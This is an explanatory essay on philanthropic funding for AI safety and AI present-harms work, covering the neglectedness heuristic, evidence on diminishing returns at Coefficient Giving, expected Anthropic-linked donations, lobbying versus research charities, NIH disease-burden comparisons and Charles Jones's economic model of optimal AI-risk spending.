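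The essay warns that people can forget this when discussing AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Someone who assumed that a solution would cost exactly $525 million would expect the extra $50 million to solve the problem. The essay recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that one's own contribution probably won't be decisive while recognising that a small chance of solving an enormous problem can still be worth paying for.

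The logarithmic rule applies only because we don't know D. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives a contrasting example from the start of the COVID pandemic, when nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine. Raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million plainly could not have supplied vaccines to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference. When we know this much about a problem, that knowledge is a better guide than the general rule.

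### Small fields with nothing good to fund

Low spending sometimes means there is little worth funding. Another comment on the same essay describes a search for groups helping people adapt to extreme heat. The commenter found none and concluded that a donor had nowhere to put the money. A patient donor could perhaps pay someone to start a group, but would then have to cover the start-up costs.

A risk may also lack a workable approach, not just organisations to work on it. The essay quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He did not consider them important problems "because we do not have an attack". Money spent on teleportation today would probably advance some neighbouring branch of physics more than teleportation itself.

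One field might receive $2 million, which fully funds its only two capable groups, while another receives $50 million and has another $10 million of good proposals waiting. The next dollar would do more good in the second field, even though the first is 25 times as neglected by total funding.

A shortage of people can have the same effect. Feng suggests that technical fields such as AI safety may lack qualified researchers more than they lack money. A simple model treats a field's effective effort as the square root of the product of its money and its staff. If the money quadruples and the number of staff stays the same, effort only doubles. The contribution of one more worker also doubles, so a field that looks crowded to a donor can still be a good one for a jobseeker. Evidence from grantmaking is needed to show whether extra money for AI risk work has run into such limits.

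### Neglected parts of well-funded problems

A field's total funding can hide large differences within it. Suppose one field receives $100 million, of which $99 million goes to research and $1 million to helping injured people seek compensation. A second field receives $10 million. If research, compensation and the second field all have the same S·k, the next dollar does ten times as much good helping people seek compensation as it does in the second field, but a donor who looked only at totals would choose the second field.

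Both AI agendas could contain gaps like this, such as civil-rights work within Humanity AI's broad programme, or safety projects outside the interests of Coefficient Giving's main funding partner. A new method can also open a gap in an old field, as fracking did by reaching gas that earlier drilling could not.

Splitting a field into parts is useful until the parts become arbitrary. Suppose someone singles out one poor person who receives no aid and calls helping her a separate cause. That cause would be infinitely neglected, even if a dollar did no more good for her than for any other poor person. Defenders of the method reply that many useful measures break down at zero, and that comparing malaria with diabetes still makes sense even if comparing "helping one particular person" with "reducing poverty" does not.

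Widening a problem can mislead just as badly. If we redefine a campaign to vaccinate 100 people to include another 100,000 whom nobody can reach because they live in a war zone, its scale rises about a thousandfold and its spending hardly changes. An analyst who assumes that tractability can fall by a factor of 100 at most will conclude that the campaign has become ten times as good an investment, even though the next dollar still goes to the original 100 people.

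The labels used in the AI debate can lead to the same mistake. "Securing humanity's future" covers far more than any current safety grant could affect, and "ending algorithmic injustice" includes many harms that long predate the software. An estimate of marginal value has to count only the part of the problem that the proposed work can affect.

### Is neglectedness worth measuring at all?

Some critics would stop treating neglectedness as a separate factor. They point out that anyone who can estimate all three of 80,000 Hours' ratios can already calculate marginal value. They would define tractability as the share of a problem that one more dollar solves, then multiply it by scale to get marginal value. Past spending would then be one of several influences on tractability. Others include political opposition, people's existing incentives to solve the problem, and how many people must cooperate.

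On a graph of good done against money spent, scale limits how high the curve can rise, past spending shows how far along it the field has come, and the other influences determine its shape. A donor wants to know how steep the curve is at the present position, which can't be worked out from past spending alone.

A donor can often estimate how much good the next dollar will do without knowing the total already spent. Britain's National Health Service considers it worth paying up to £20,000 for one extra year of healthy life, and the charity evaluator GiveWell has put the cost of saving a child's life with malaria nets at about $7,500. Those two figures are enough for a donor to favour the nets.

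Direct estimates are possible even for work with uncertain results. The economist Lant Pritchett compared a programme for very poor households, which returned about $1.70 per dollar, with the whole economics profession. He estimated that fifty years of the world's economists cost roughly $300 billion and that China's change of economic strategy produced gains of $14 trillion. If economists' only effect had been to raise the chance of that change by 4 percentage points, their work would have returned nearly $1.90 per dollar. Again, the comparison does not depend on how neglected either option is.

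*Should you still use the ITN framework?* (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness) also argues that rough calculations of this kind are better, because outsiders can understand them more easily and can challenge the facts they depend on.

Other critics object to using percentages. A gift of $100 to a charity with $100,000 raises its resources by 0.1%, while a gift of $200 to one with $1 million raises them by only 0.02%. The larger gift looks smaller because other people had already given more to the second charity. That is the right result if returns are logarithmic. If they are not, a higher tractability estimate could correct for this, but people who use a standard guess for tractability won't make that correction.

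Funding totals are especially likely to mislead when a problem is large. Building a reliable system of global governance involves far more work than eliminating a single parasitic disease, so good opportunities should take much longer to run out. Defenders of comparing totals respond that in a crowded field someone else would probably have done the same work anyway. But that depends on the share of useful posts already filled. A newcomer may be harder to replace in a huge field with a third of its posts filled than in a tiny one with half filled.

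The main defence of splitting marginal value into three factors is practical. Few people could say what $1,000 would achieve in AI safety. They may find it easier to estimate the value of solving the problem, how much progress doubling the effort would bring, and how much donors now spend, and they can check each estimate separately. 80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are sensible where good data exist. It uses the three factors where direct estimates are very hard to make, as in political advocacy and original research, which make up much of the work on both AI agendas.

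### What if earlier donors chose well?

Other donors' choices set the existing totals, and if they chose well, the next dollar does no more good for a problem with a small total than for one with a large total. Suppose every donor to three problems has the same values and always gives where the next dollar does the most good. If the problems have S·k of 100, 400 and 500, the donors will split a combined $100 million into $10 million, $40 million and $50 million. The next $1 million then does about 10 units of good in any of the three.

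Under these conditions, donors leave a problem unfunded because even the first dollar would do less good there than elsewhere. (The logarithmic curve cannot describe such a problem, because it gives the first dollar unlimited value.) Across all problems, funded and unfunded, the more neglected ones would then tend to have lower marginal value.

Real donors disagree with each other and make mistakes, so the totals carry some information, but less than the simple theory implies, because other donors may know things that a newcomer doesn't. Suppose two problems look identical to her, but one has $10 million in funding and the other has $40 million. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar seems to do four times as much good on the first problem. If the second problem's donors have good reason to think its S·k is twice as large, that advantage falls to a factor of two, and if it is four times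 as large, the advantage disappears.

The usual reply is that neglect is still a good sign when it comes from a difference in values. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that someone who cares about a problem X times as much as the average person can expect to have X times as much impact by working on it, judged by her own values. If other donors have divided their money so that every option looks equally good to them, that problem will look X times as good to her as the others.

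Supporters of either AI agenda could make this argument, one side on behalf of future generations and the other on behalf of people it thinks rich donors overlook. By the same reasoning, comparing totals might be more informative between the agendas than within them. The two sets of donors value different things, so nothing pushes the marginal values of their grants towards equality by any common standard. A single foundation comparing safety grants does try to equalise their marginal values, so a small budget line in its portfolio is a weaker sign of a missed opportunity.

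### A cheap first screen

Most defenders of the heuristic claim only that a donor who knows nothing else has a reason to look at large, neglected problems before problems that are neither. The heuristic relies on funding totals, which are much easier to find than the slope of a returns curve. Cotton-Barratt assumes logarithmic returns for similar reasons, since the assumption is simple and requires no knowledge of how far a field has progressed. 80,000 Hours adds that trying a new problem produces information, since a problem that nobody has attempted may turn out to be easier than it looks.

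Critics reply that even a brief look at the available projects is stronger evidence than the total, and that people often treat the screen as final, for instance by dismissing climate change as not very neglected. Ruling out a whole field also rules out any neglected work inside it.

The method works best as a screen for very large differences. 80,000 Hours contrasts about $300 billion of annual spending on global health with less than $100 million on factory farming, more than a thousandfold gap. On its scoring scale, two points represent a factor of ten. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when total scores differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100, and it calls a difference of three points or fewer more of a close call. On that scale, the 2026 forecast ratio of 18.5 to 1 between the AI agendas is worth about 2.5 points, and the 2025 ratio of 5.7 to 1 is worth 1.5. Even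 someone who thought the two agendas equal in scale and tractability would therefore face a close call between them.

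## Has extra money in AI risk work met diminishing returns?

The largest funder of work on catastrophic risk reports that returns have not fallen as its spending has grown, but it is judging its own grants, and most of their results are years away. There is much less comparable evidence for work on present harms.

### Three times the money, about the same quality

The most direct observation comes from *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) by Jake Mendel, who makes grants for technical AI safety research at the organization. He wrote that his team had made $40 million of grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. The team's headcount tripled over roughly the same period. By the team's own judgement, the spread of impact per dollar "stayed about the same", so the best and the marginal projects each received about three times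 as much money.

If the team's grants were the whole field and returns were logarithmic, going from $40 million to $140 million would cut the value of the next dollar to 29% of its earlier level. If the team is right, there was no such drop, because its $40 million total in 2024 reflected a shortage of people to find and judge projects rather than a shortage of good projects. An extra $100 million that year might then have achieved very little, since there was nobody to spend it.

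Evaluators can also create opportunities. The researcher Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 to pay for computing time. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try something bigger, and they went on to found Theorem, a company that works on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended. In a comment on Mendel's post, a colleague thought the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in interpretability and theory without Mendel, because the colleague knew those areas less well. If each new evaluator opens a new area, spending can grow for a while without each new grant going to a weaker project than the last.

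The observation doesn't show what more money alone would have achieved, because staff and money grew together. If output is proportional to the square root of money times staff, tripling both triples output, which is what Mendel's team believes it saw, but tripling only the money raises output by 73%.

AI also changed between the two years. Coefficient Giving admitted in October 2025 that it had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI models were raising the returns to technical safety work. Better models gave researchers new tools, and more qualified people wanted to work on safety. Extra money could therefore have had diminishing returns at any given moment while returns rose at every level of spending, leaving the quality of grants about the same. This matters a good deal to anyone predicting returns at $1 billion a year, though it makes no difference to someone who gave in 2025.

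### How far to trust the funder's judgement

Mendel was writing to recruit colleagues, and he had made some of the grants himself. He gave no scores for either year's grants, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. His team had only three grant investigators even after it grew.

Coefficient Giving wants every dollar it spends to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving that dollar to a person on a $50,000 salary, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Its staff have little data to calculate whether AI safety grants meet this target. 80,000 Hours reports that evaluators in this field mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants, and use rough calculations for narrower questions, such as a bill's chance of passing. Evaluators working this way could easily miss a one-third decline in returns. 80,000 Hours is not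 a fully independent source, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder and once employed the author of the review.

Early impressions of a grant can also be wrong. Coefficient Giving's chief executive recalls that some early grants did not look especially promising but later proved important. Theorem has done well commercially, joining the start-up programme Y Combinator and raising money at a high valuation. But investors valued it as a business, and its effect on catastrophic risk will take much longer to judge.

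People who know the field also disagree about what a good grant is. Another commenter on Mendel's post, who had spoken with Coefficient Giving three times, thought most of its evaluators lacked a detailed understanding of the hardest parts of AI alignment. The commenter guessed that hiring one person with that understanding could roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. Impact per dollar could therefore have held steady by the team's standards and still been low throughout by the commenter's.

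### Why money can sit unspent

Julian Hazell, who worked on AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving before joining the Astralis Foundation, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. On that estimate, the $1,852 million expected from thirteen funders in 2026 comes to $31 million to $62 million per evaluator. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told applicants that a new evaluator would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the extra hire the money would usually stay in an account for another year.

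The shortage of evaluators is partly the result of a choice to keep hiring standards high. When Mendel got his job, he was the only candidate still under consideration. He says the team will lower its standard slightly, but that lowering it a lot would do harm in the long run. A funder with lower standards would have more evaluators but would presumably make more bad grants.

A funder can also have each evaluator give out more money. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. These changes helped spending grow much faster than the number of evaluators would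 suggest, so the observation from 2025 is a weak guide to 2026. Diminishing returns might appear first in larger grants to existing groups, because a group has usually funded its most useful work before it expands.

Founders are in short supply, as well as evaluators. Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, such as policy work in many neglected countries. Hiring more evaluators helps with this only if they can persuade capable people to start projects.

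Some groups still need money. A funder may not have had time to reassess a group since the group's plans grew, or may think the group's next project is useful but falls below the standard for a grant. The group may also be refusing to take more from a donor it already depends on. Another evaluator at the same funder would clearly help only in the first case. A donor with different standards could fill the second gap, and almost any other donor could fill the third.

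### Dependence on one donor

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the thirteen funders' money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026, according to Manifund's figures. Because its share was so large, its slowness to fund technical research could have left good projects with no funding from anyone. Coefficient Giving said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some of that work.

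This dependence may also help explain Coefficient Giving's claim that it can usually find grants for outside donors that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Many grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. If a group wants equal amounts from Good Ventures and outside donors, each outside dollar lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

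Suppose a dollar does *v* times as much good at such a group as in Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outside dollar does *v* directly. It also draws in a second dollar from Good Ventures, which does *v* there instead of 1 elsewhere, so the total effect is 2*v* − 1. A group 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant would then give the outside donor a multiple of 2, and a group 3 times as good would give a multiple of 5. The published range could therefore arise even if outside donors don't have access to far better projects. This holds only while Good Ventures has money waiting and the group can use both dollars equally well.

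The multiple would fall as more donors arrived, even if the projects stayed just as good. Coefficient Giving did not show the calculation behind its estimate.

### The money expected from Anthropic

Many new donors may now arrive at once. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which made its founders' 80% pledge worth $112 billion, according to James Pollard of the Associated Press. Less than a month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had valued the pledge at the latest private share price. The pledge's value rose by about 40% without any founder promising more. A fall in the share price could reduce it just as quickly, and Anthropic described the pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

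Employees may give too. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes a scheme that matches employee donations at up to 3 to 1, so a $1 donation could become $4. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nan Ransohoff estimates giving by Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation at $37–100 billion a year across all causes. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would equal the total expected from the thirteen funders in 2026.

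In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) modelled what might happen if money grew faster than the field's ability to use it. In the central scenario, the money available for AI safety grows about 31-fold, from $220 million in 2025 to $6.84 billion in 2028, while the amount the field can use responsibly grows only 4.2-fold, to $920 million. Unused money reaches about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and the field catches up in 2033.

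PierreChuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and its estimate of the field's capacity already looks doubtful. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, while the model's estimate of capacity doesn't reach $920 million until 2028. The model's stricter definition of AI safety may explain part of the difference. The rest would mean either that the field can use more money than the model assumes or that funders are already spending faster than grantees can use the money well, and spending totals would look the same in both cases.

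The expected money changes what is worth funding now. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. If it is right, a donor who expects much more money to arrive in 2028 has a reason to pay for evaluators and new organisations before then, and less reason to save for research grants that later donors could easily cover. If the money never comes, some of those organisations will have grown larger than their donors can support.

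### Research charities and lobbying groups

*if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, an essay addressed to donors, argues that the large total funding for AI safety hides a shortage of money for lobbying. It compares two kinds of American nonprofit, named after sections of the tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, which can do only limited lobbying, but not gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, which can lobby without limit.

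The essay lists large recent grants to charities that do research or training, including $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research and nearly $40 million to ML Alignment and Theory Scholars. It compares these grants with the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent on lobbying in 2025. Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of that year.

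The contrast is inexact because it compares grants that may last several years with one group's spending on one activity in a single year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the announcement behind another of the essay's examples, likewise reports commitments secured in 2025, not a year's spending. The essay itself mentions that Anthropic gave $20 million, about 65 times the $310,000, to Public First Action, a lobbying group.

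The essay also counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025, based on a search for the word "policy". A commenter named several more, each over $1 million, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security, though the essay's author believed all the recipients were still charities. Another commenter thought the shortage affected every kind of advocacy, including campaigns on AI risk by charities such as Palisade and PauseAI.

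Lobbying groups could plausibly be short of funding because tax rules discourage many foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes from supporting them. Coefficient Giving can support them, but the essay's author thinks it worries about its reputation. Individuals face neither constraint, though they give up the tax deduction. In the essay's example, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. For the same personal cost, a lobbying group would receive only $658,750, and each dollar would have to do at least 1.5 times as much good to make it the better choice.

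Whether extra money for political work on AI risk has met diminishing returns is so far a matter of opinion. In an October 2025 comment on the essay *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, favoured giving more to AIPN, which lobbies Congress, although he believed it already had funding for most of 2026. He has also estimated that gifts to politicians and political action committees do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups. The essay repeats that figure without verifying it. Political giving seems small beside research, but nobody in this exchange estimated how much another $1 million would change the chance of passing a particular law.

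### Present harms

Funders of work on present harms have published much less evidence on this question. The ideal counterpart to Mendel's observation would come from a foundation that had tripled its grants for work against, say, discriminatory hiring software and compared the results. Humanity AI made its first pooled grants only in 2026, so it is too new to offer that comparison.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $10 million in grants of $75,000 to $1 million, lasting up to three years, so it could fund as few as 10 projects or as many as 133. Humanity AI has not fixed the split between small and large grants in advance and will decide based on the strength of the applications. The number of good applications it has to turn down would be some evidence about unmet demand, but the call does not include that number.

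A raw count of applications would be less informative. The call invites people who have never thought of themselves as having a role in shaping AI, which should bring in many applicants, but it excludes projects that only do research or teach people to use AI. If 1,000 groups asked for an average of $300,000 each, the requests would total $300 million, 30 times the money available. But if only 50 of the proposals were eligible and good, those would cost $15 million, and the real shortfall would be $5 million.

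The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund shows that a funder can find many community groups to support through one open call. Its first 208 grants averaged about $195,000 and were unrestricted. But these groups mostly work on spreading the benefits of AI, so their number is weak evidence about demand for work on discrimination or surveillance.

The fund also shows how much checking small grants can require. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution equaled about 820 grants of that average size. If present-harms work consists mainly of small local projects, a foundation trying to triple its giving might run short of evaluators well before a funder of large laboratories would.

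Closures and budget cuts among grantees would need similar care to interpret. If a legal clinic closes after losing a grant, that shows it needed the money, but not that its cases would have done more good than whatever the funder paid for instead. It would help to know whether another group took over the clients and, if not, what happened to them.

### What funders would have to publish

Funders on both sides could let outsiders make a rough estimate of marginal value without naming a single rejected applicant. For each year, they would need to publish:

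- the total value of the applications they received, divided into those they funded, those they judged too weak, those outside their remit and those they had no time to assess
- the scores they gave to the weakest projects they funded and the strongest they rejected, on a scale that stays the same from year to year
- how much money they had available and did not spend, and how many staff assessed grants
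- what grantees would have cut with 20% less money and added with 20% more
- how many rejected projects went ahead anyway with money from someone else.

Suppose a funder received applications for $100 million. It funded $30 million, rejected $50 million as too weak and never assessed the other $20 million. Extra money with no extra staff would go to projects it had judged too weak, or stay in the bank, so the $70 million in unfunded applications would not by itself show that the funder needed more money. More evaluators would be able to assess the remaining $20 million, and if 30% of it were as good as the projects already funded, they would find $6 million of good projects.

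Scores still depend on the funder's own judgement. To test Mendel's observation, Coefficient Giving could mix its 2024 and 2025 grants together, hide the dates and ask outside experts to rate the results after a few years. For a stricter test, a funder with 40 proposals of about equal merit and enough money for 20 could choose by lottery, then later compare what the funded and unfunded applicants had achieved. That would measure the good done by grants near the cut-off, which is where the next dollar would go.

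Even then, an 8 out of 10 from Humanity AI would not mean the same thing as an 8 out of 10 from Coefficient Giving. Comparing the two agendas would require both funders to rate some of the same grants and explain how they weigh preventing a wrongful arrest this year against slightly lowering the chance of a catastrophe.

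## Can spending be judged against the size of each risk?

Funders of the two agendas do not score their grants on a common scale, so people often compare each agenda's budget with the damage it is meant to prevent. Medical researchers have made such comparisons since the 1990s, with better data than anyone has on AI. They find that a problem's size explains only part of how much funding it receives, and that funding out of proportion to size is not always a mistake. For AI, estimates of a risk's size can differ more than a hundredfold, and some of the damage has no agreed unit of measurement.

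### Disease and the research budget

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of medical research. To compare its budget with the harm diseases do, researchers use the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A death 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs. Living for ten years with a condition rated at 0.2, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death, counts as 2.

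DALYs include harm from conditions that rarely kill. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) compared the burden of 29 conditions with NIH funding for 2006. In 2004, depression directly caused about 1,000 deaths in North America, while ischaemic heart disease caused 531,000. But depression accounted for 4.6 million DALYs, more than any of the other 28 conditions.

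Disease burden, measured in DALYs, explained 33% of the variation in funding, down from 39% ten years earlier. AIDS research received $2.9 billion, which was $2.474 billion more than its burden predicted. Depression research received $335 million, which was $719 million less than predicted. That comes to about $5,000 per DALY for AIDS and $73 for depression.

The prediction describes what the NIH usually pays for a disease of a given burden, which may not be what it ought to pay. A disease with twice the burden of another typically received only 37% more money. Gillum and colleagues also tried a model that adjusted for hospital stays and charges and predicted no funding for a disease with no burden. Under this model, funding for conditions affecting newborns was $194 million below prediction instead of $297 million above it, and funding for asthma was $40 million above instead of $198 million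 below. AIDS and depression stayed at or near the extremes, so the method identified very large mismatches more reliably than moderate ones.

Even the strength of the overall link between funding and disease burden depends on the statistical method. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) found that, with AIDS left out, no measure of burden explained more than about 5% of the variation in 2019 funding. Carter and Gevorkian compared each disease's share of the money directly with its share of the burden, whereas Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which keep a few very large budgets from dominating the result.

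Past funding predicts present funding much better than disease burden does. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues studied 46 diseases in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category in 2008 and 2019* (2021) and found a correlation of 0.88 between the diseases' funding in those two years. On its own, burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variation in that year's funding, but it was not statistically significant once the model included past funding. Diseases whose burden grew fastest did not reliably get the largest increases in funding.

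Dementia was the biggest exception. Its research funding rose from $530 million to almost $2.4 billion after inflation, while its share of the national burden barely changed. Carter and Gevorkian attribute the increase to Congress's decision to set aside money for Alzheimer's disease. Budgets can therefore stay the same for years out of habit and then change for political reasons, with little connection to the size of the problem.

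### Why the NIH does not simply follow burden

The NIH has reasons for not funding research strictly in proportion to disease burden. Wolinetz and Rockey explain in *Burden of Disease and NIH Funding Priorities* that some fields are riper for progress than others, so the same investment can have very different returns. Better brain imaging, for example, let researchers study diseases in ways they could not have attempted a decade earlier. Basic research may help with many diseases and can't be assigned to any one of them. The NIH also funds work on rare diseases, which would get very little under a strict rule, and on threats such as Ebola, whose present burden is a poor guide to the harm an uncontained epidemic would cause.

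These reasons could justify almost any budget. Ballreich and colleagues doubt that they explain the actual one, because scientific opportunities would have to stay spread across diseases in much the same way for 11 or even 21 years. They suggest a more likely cause is that researchers and officials who have built careers around a disease argue for maintaining its funding.

Past spending can also reduce the burden against which current spending is judged, as happened with AIDS. Annual AIDS deaths in the United States fell from 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013, largely because of drugs that came out of research, according to Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*. AIDS looked overfunded in 2006 partly because earlier spending had already reduced its burden. Cutting budgets in line with burden would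 penalise success and might let an infectious disease return.

Money does not always bring such results. Across 38 disease categories, Nimgaonkar and colleagues found no significant link between total NIH funding from 2006 to 2017 and the change in burden. The burden of drug abuse grew even though research funding rose, partly because of prescribing habits and the arrival of fentanyl. Eleven years may be too short for research to affect health, so the money was not necessarily wasted. Still, the result shows that a donor needs to know how much of a burden more spending would remove, as well as how large the burden is.

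### An economic model of AI risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models this question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a disease that had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the chance that AI will kill any given person over the next decade or two is at least that high.

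In the model, a typical American divides income between consumption and safety spending for one period, which lasts ten years in the main case. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or does not. Safety spending should rise until the well-being lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the well-being gained from a lower risk:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

Here c is consumption and x is safety spending. The term u′(c) is the well-being from one more dollar of consumption, and −δ′(x) is the amount by which one more dollar of safety spending lowers the probability of extinction, δ. V is the well-being in the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, the condition becomes:

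s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious guess is 0.01, so 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. When US agencies write safety rules, they value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times average yearly consumption. Multiplying the effectiveness, the risk and this ratio gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the best level of spending is a little under 1.8% of GDP.

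Jones then replaces the cautious guess with a curve that relates spending to the reduction in risk. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Most of the increase from 1.8% to 15.8% comes from effectiveness, which is 0.275 at the new optimum instead of 0.01. The other two factors are lower than before. The remaining risk is 0.67%, and the value of life is about 102 times consumption once the model allows for ageing, discounting and the consumption given up. The product of the three factors is about 18.8%, which corresponds to a spending share of 15.8%.

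| Change to the main case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, instead of 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Twenty years to prepare instead of ten | 10.2 |

Making safety work more effective can lower the best budget, because less money is then needed to remove most of the removable risk. This happens when spending a year's GDP removes 80% of that risk.

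Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the uncertain quantities, including the risk, which ranged from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is about 170 times the $1.85 billion that the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

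A second economic model supports a similar conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large spending on safety, and that in some cases people would do better not to develop the technology at all.

### When the best spending is zero

In 33.1% of Jones's simulations the best spending was nothing. This happens when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones gives an approximate test, in which spending is worthwhile only if the following product is greater than 1:

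share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove × years of spending × value of the lives lost to the removable risk

The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, where the 0.6 means that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of a year's GDP. If spending were five times less effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best budget to zero, even though the risk would still be 1%, so a large risk justifies spending only if the spending reduces it enough. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were ten times smaller, at 0.1%.

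Nobody has measured how well safety spending works, and Jones assumed a range for it. In his simulations, spending a year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely. If he had given more weight to values near zero, more of the runs would have ended with no spending.

The published percentages also look too high because the model seems to weigh the value of life against one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. Ten years of spending at 15.8% of GDP would cost about $134,000 per American. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 at the $7.5 million that Jones puts on a life ten years from now. Jones does spread the cost over time in his introduction, where he divides a willingness to pay of $100,000 across 10 to 20 years. If all ten years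 of costs count, the first dollar in the main case returns only about 30 cents, and the best spending under those assumptions is zero.

This correction is of little use for judging budgets as small as today's. On Jones's curve, each dollar of the first billion is hardly more effective than each dollar of the next trillion, but a small field might well contain a few cheap projects that matter a great deal. A simpler approach is to calculate how effective current spending has to be to justify its cost. With the lives of 340 million Americans valued at $7.5 million each, a year's spending of $1.85 billion breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.7 in a million. That is a small reduction, but no one has shown whether the grants achieve it.

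Two economists who discussed Jones's work question whether spending is the right way to reduce AI risk. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, and he thinks this will not happen because AI is too valuable. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. If they are right, the main sacrifice for safety would be the benefits people forgo while AI advances more slowly, and grant totals would leave out nearly all of that loss. Funders of technical research are betting that some methods can make powerful systems safer without such a delay.

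### What governments pay to avoid extinction

Current government spending on a comparable threat offers another test of Jones's figures. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest much more in reducing AI risk, but doubts that governments value protection from extinction as highly as Jones assumes. She uses the example of asteroids. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one.

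Chevalier estimates that such efforts lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000, for at most about $3 billion. With 340 million people at risk, that saves about 4,100 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark.

Low spending could mean that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. It could also mean that voters struggle to judge very small probabilities. A 2023 Pew Research Center survey found that 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, which fits the second explanation better. If that explanation is right, the asteroid budget would be too small and a poor standard for judging AI spending.

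Countries also have a reason to spend too little, because if one deflects an asteroid, the others are protected without paying. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse with AI. If one country accepts costly limits on development, others may speed up to take the business, which would undo some of the safety gained.

### Spending per expected death

Donors can compare spending with the expected number of deaths without a full economic model. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of extinction per decade means 820,000 expected deaths per decade, or 82,000 a year. A 1% chance means 8.2 million a year. The expected $1.85 billion of funding is about $22,600 per expected death in the first case and $226 in the second.

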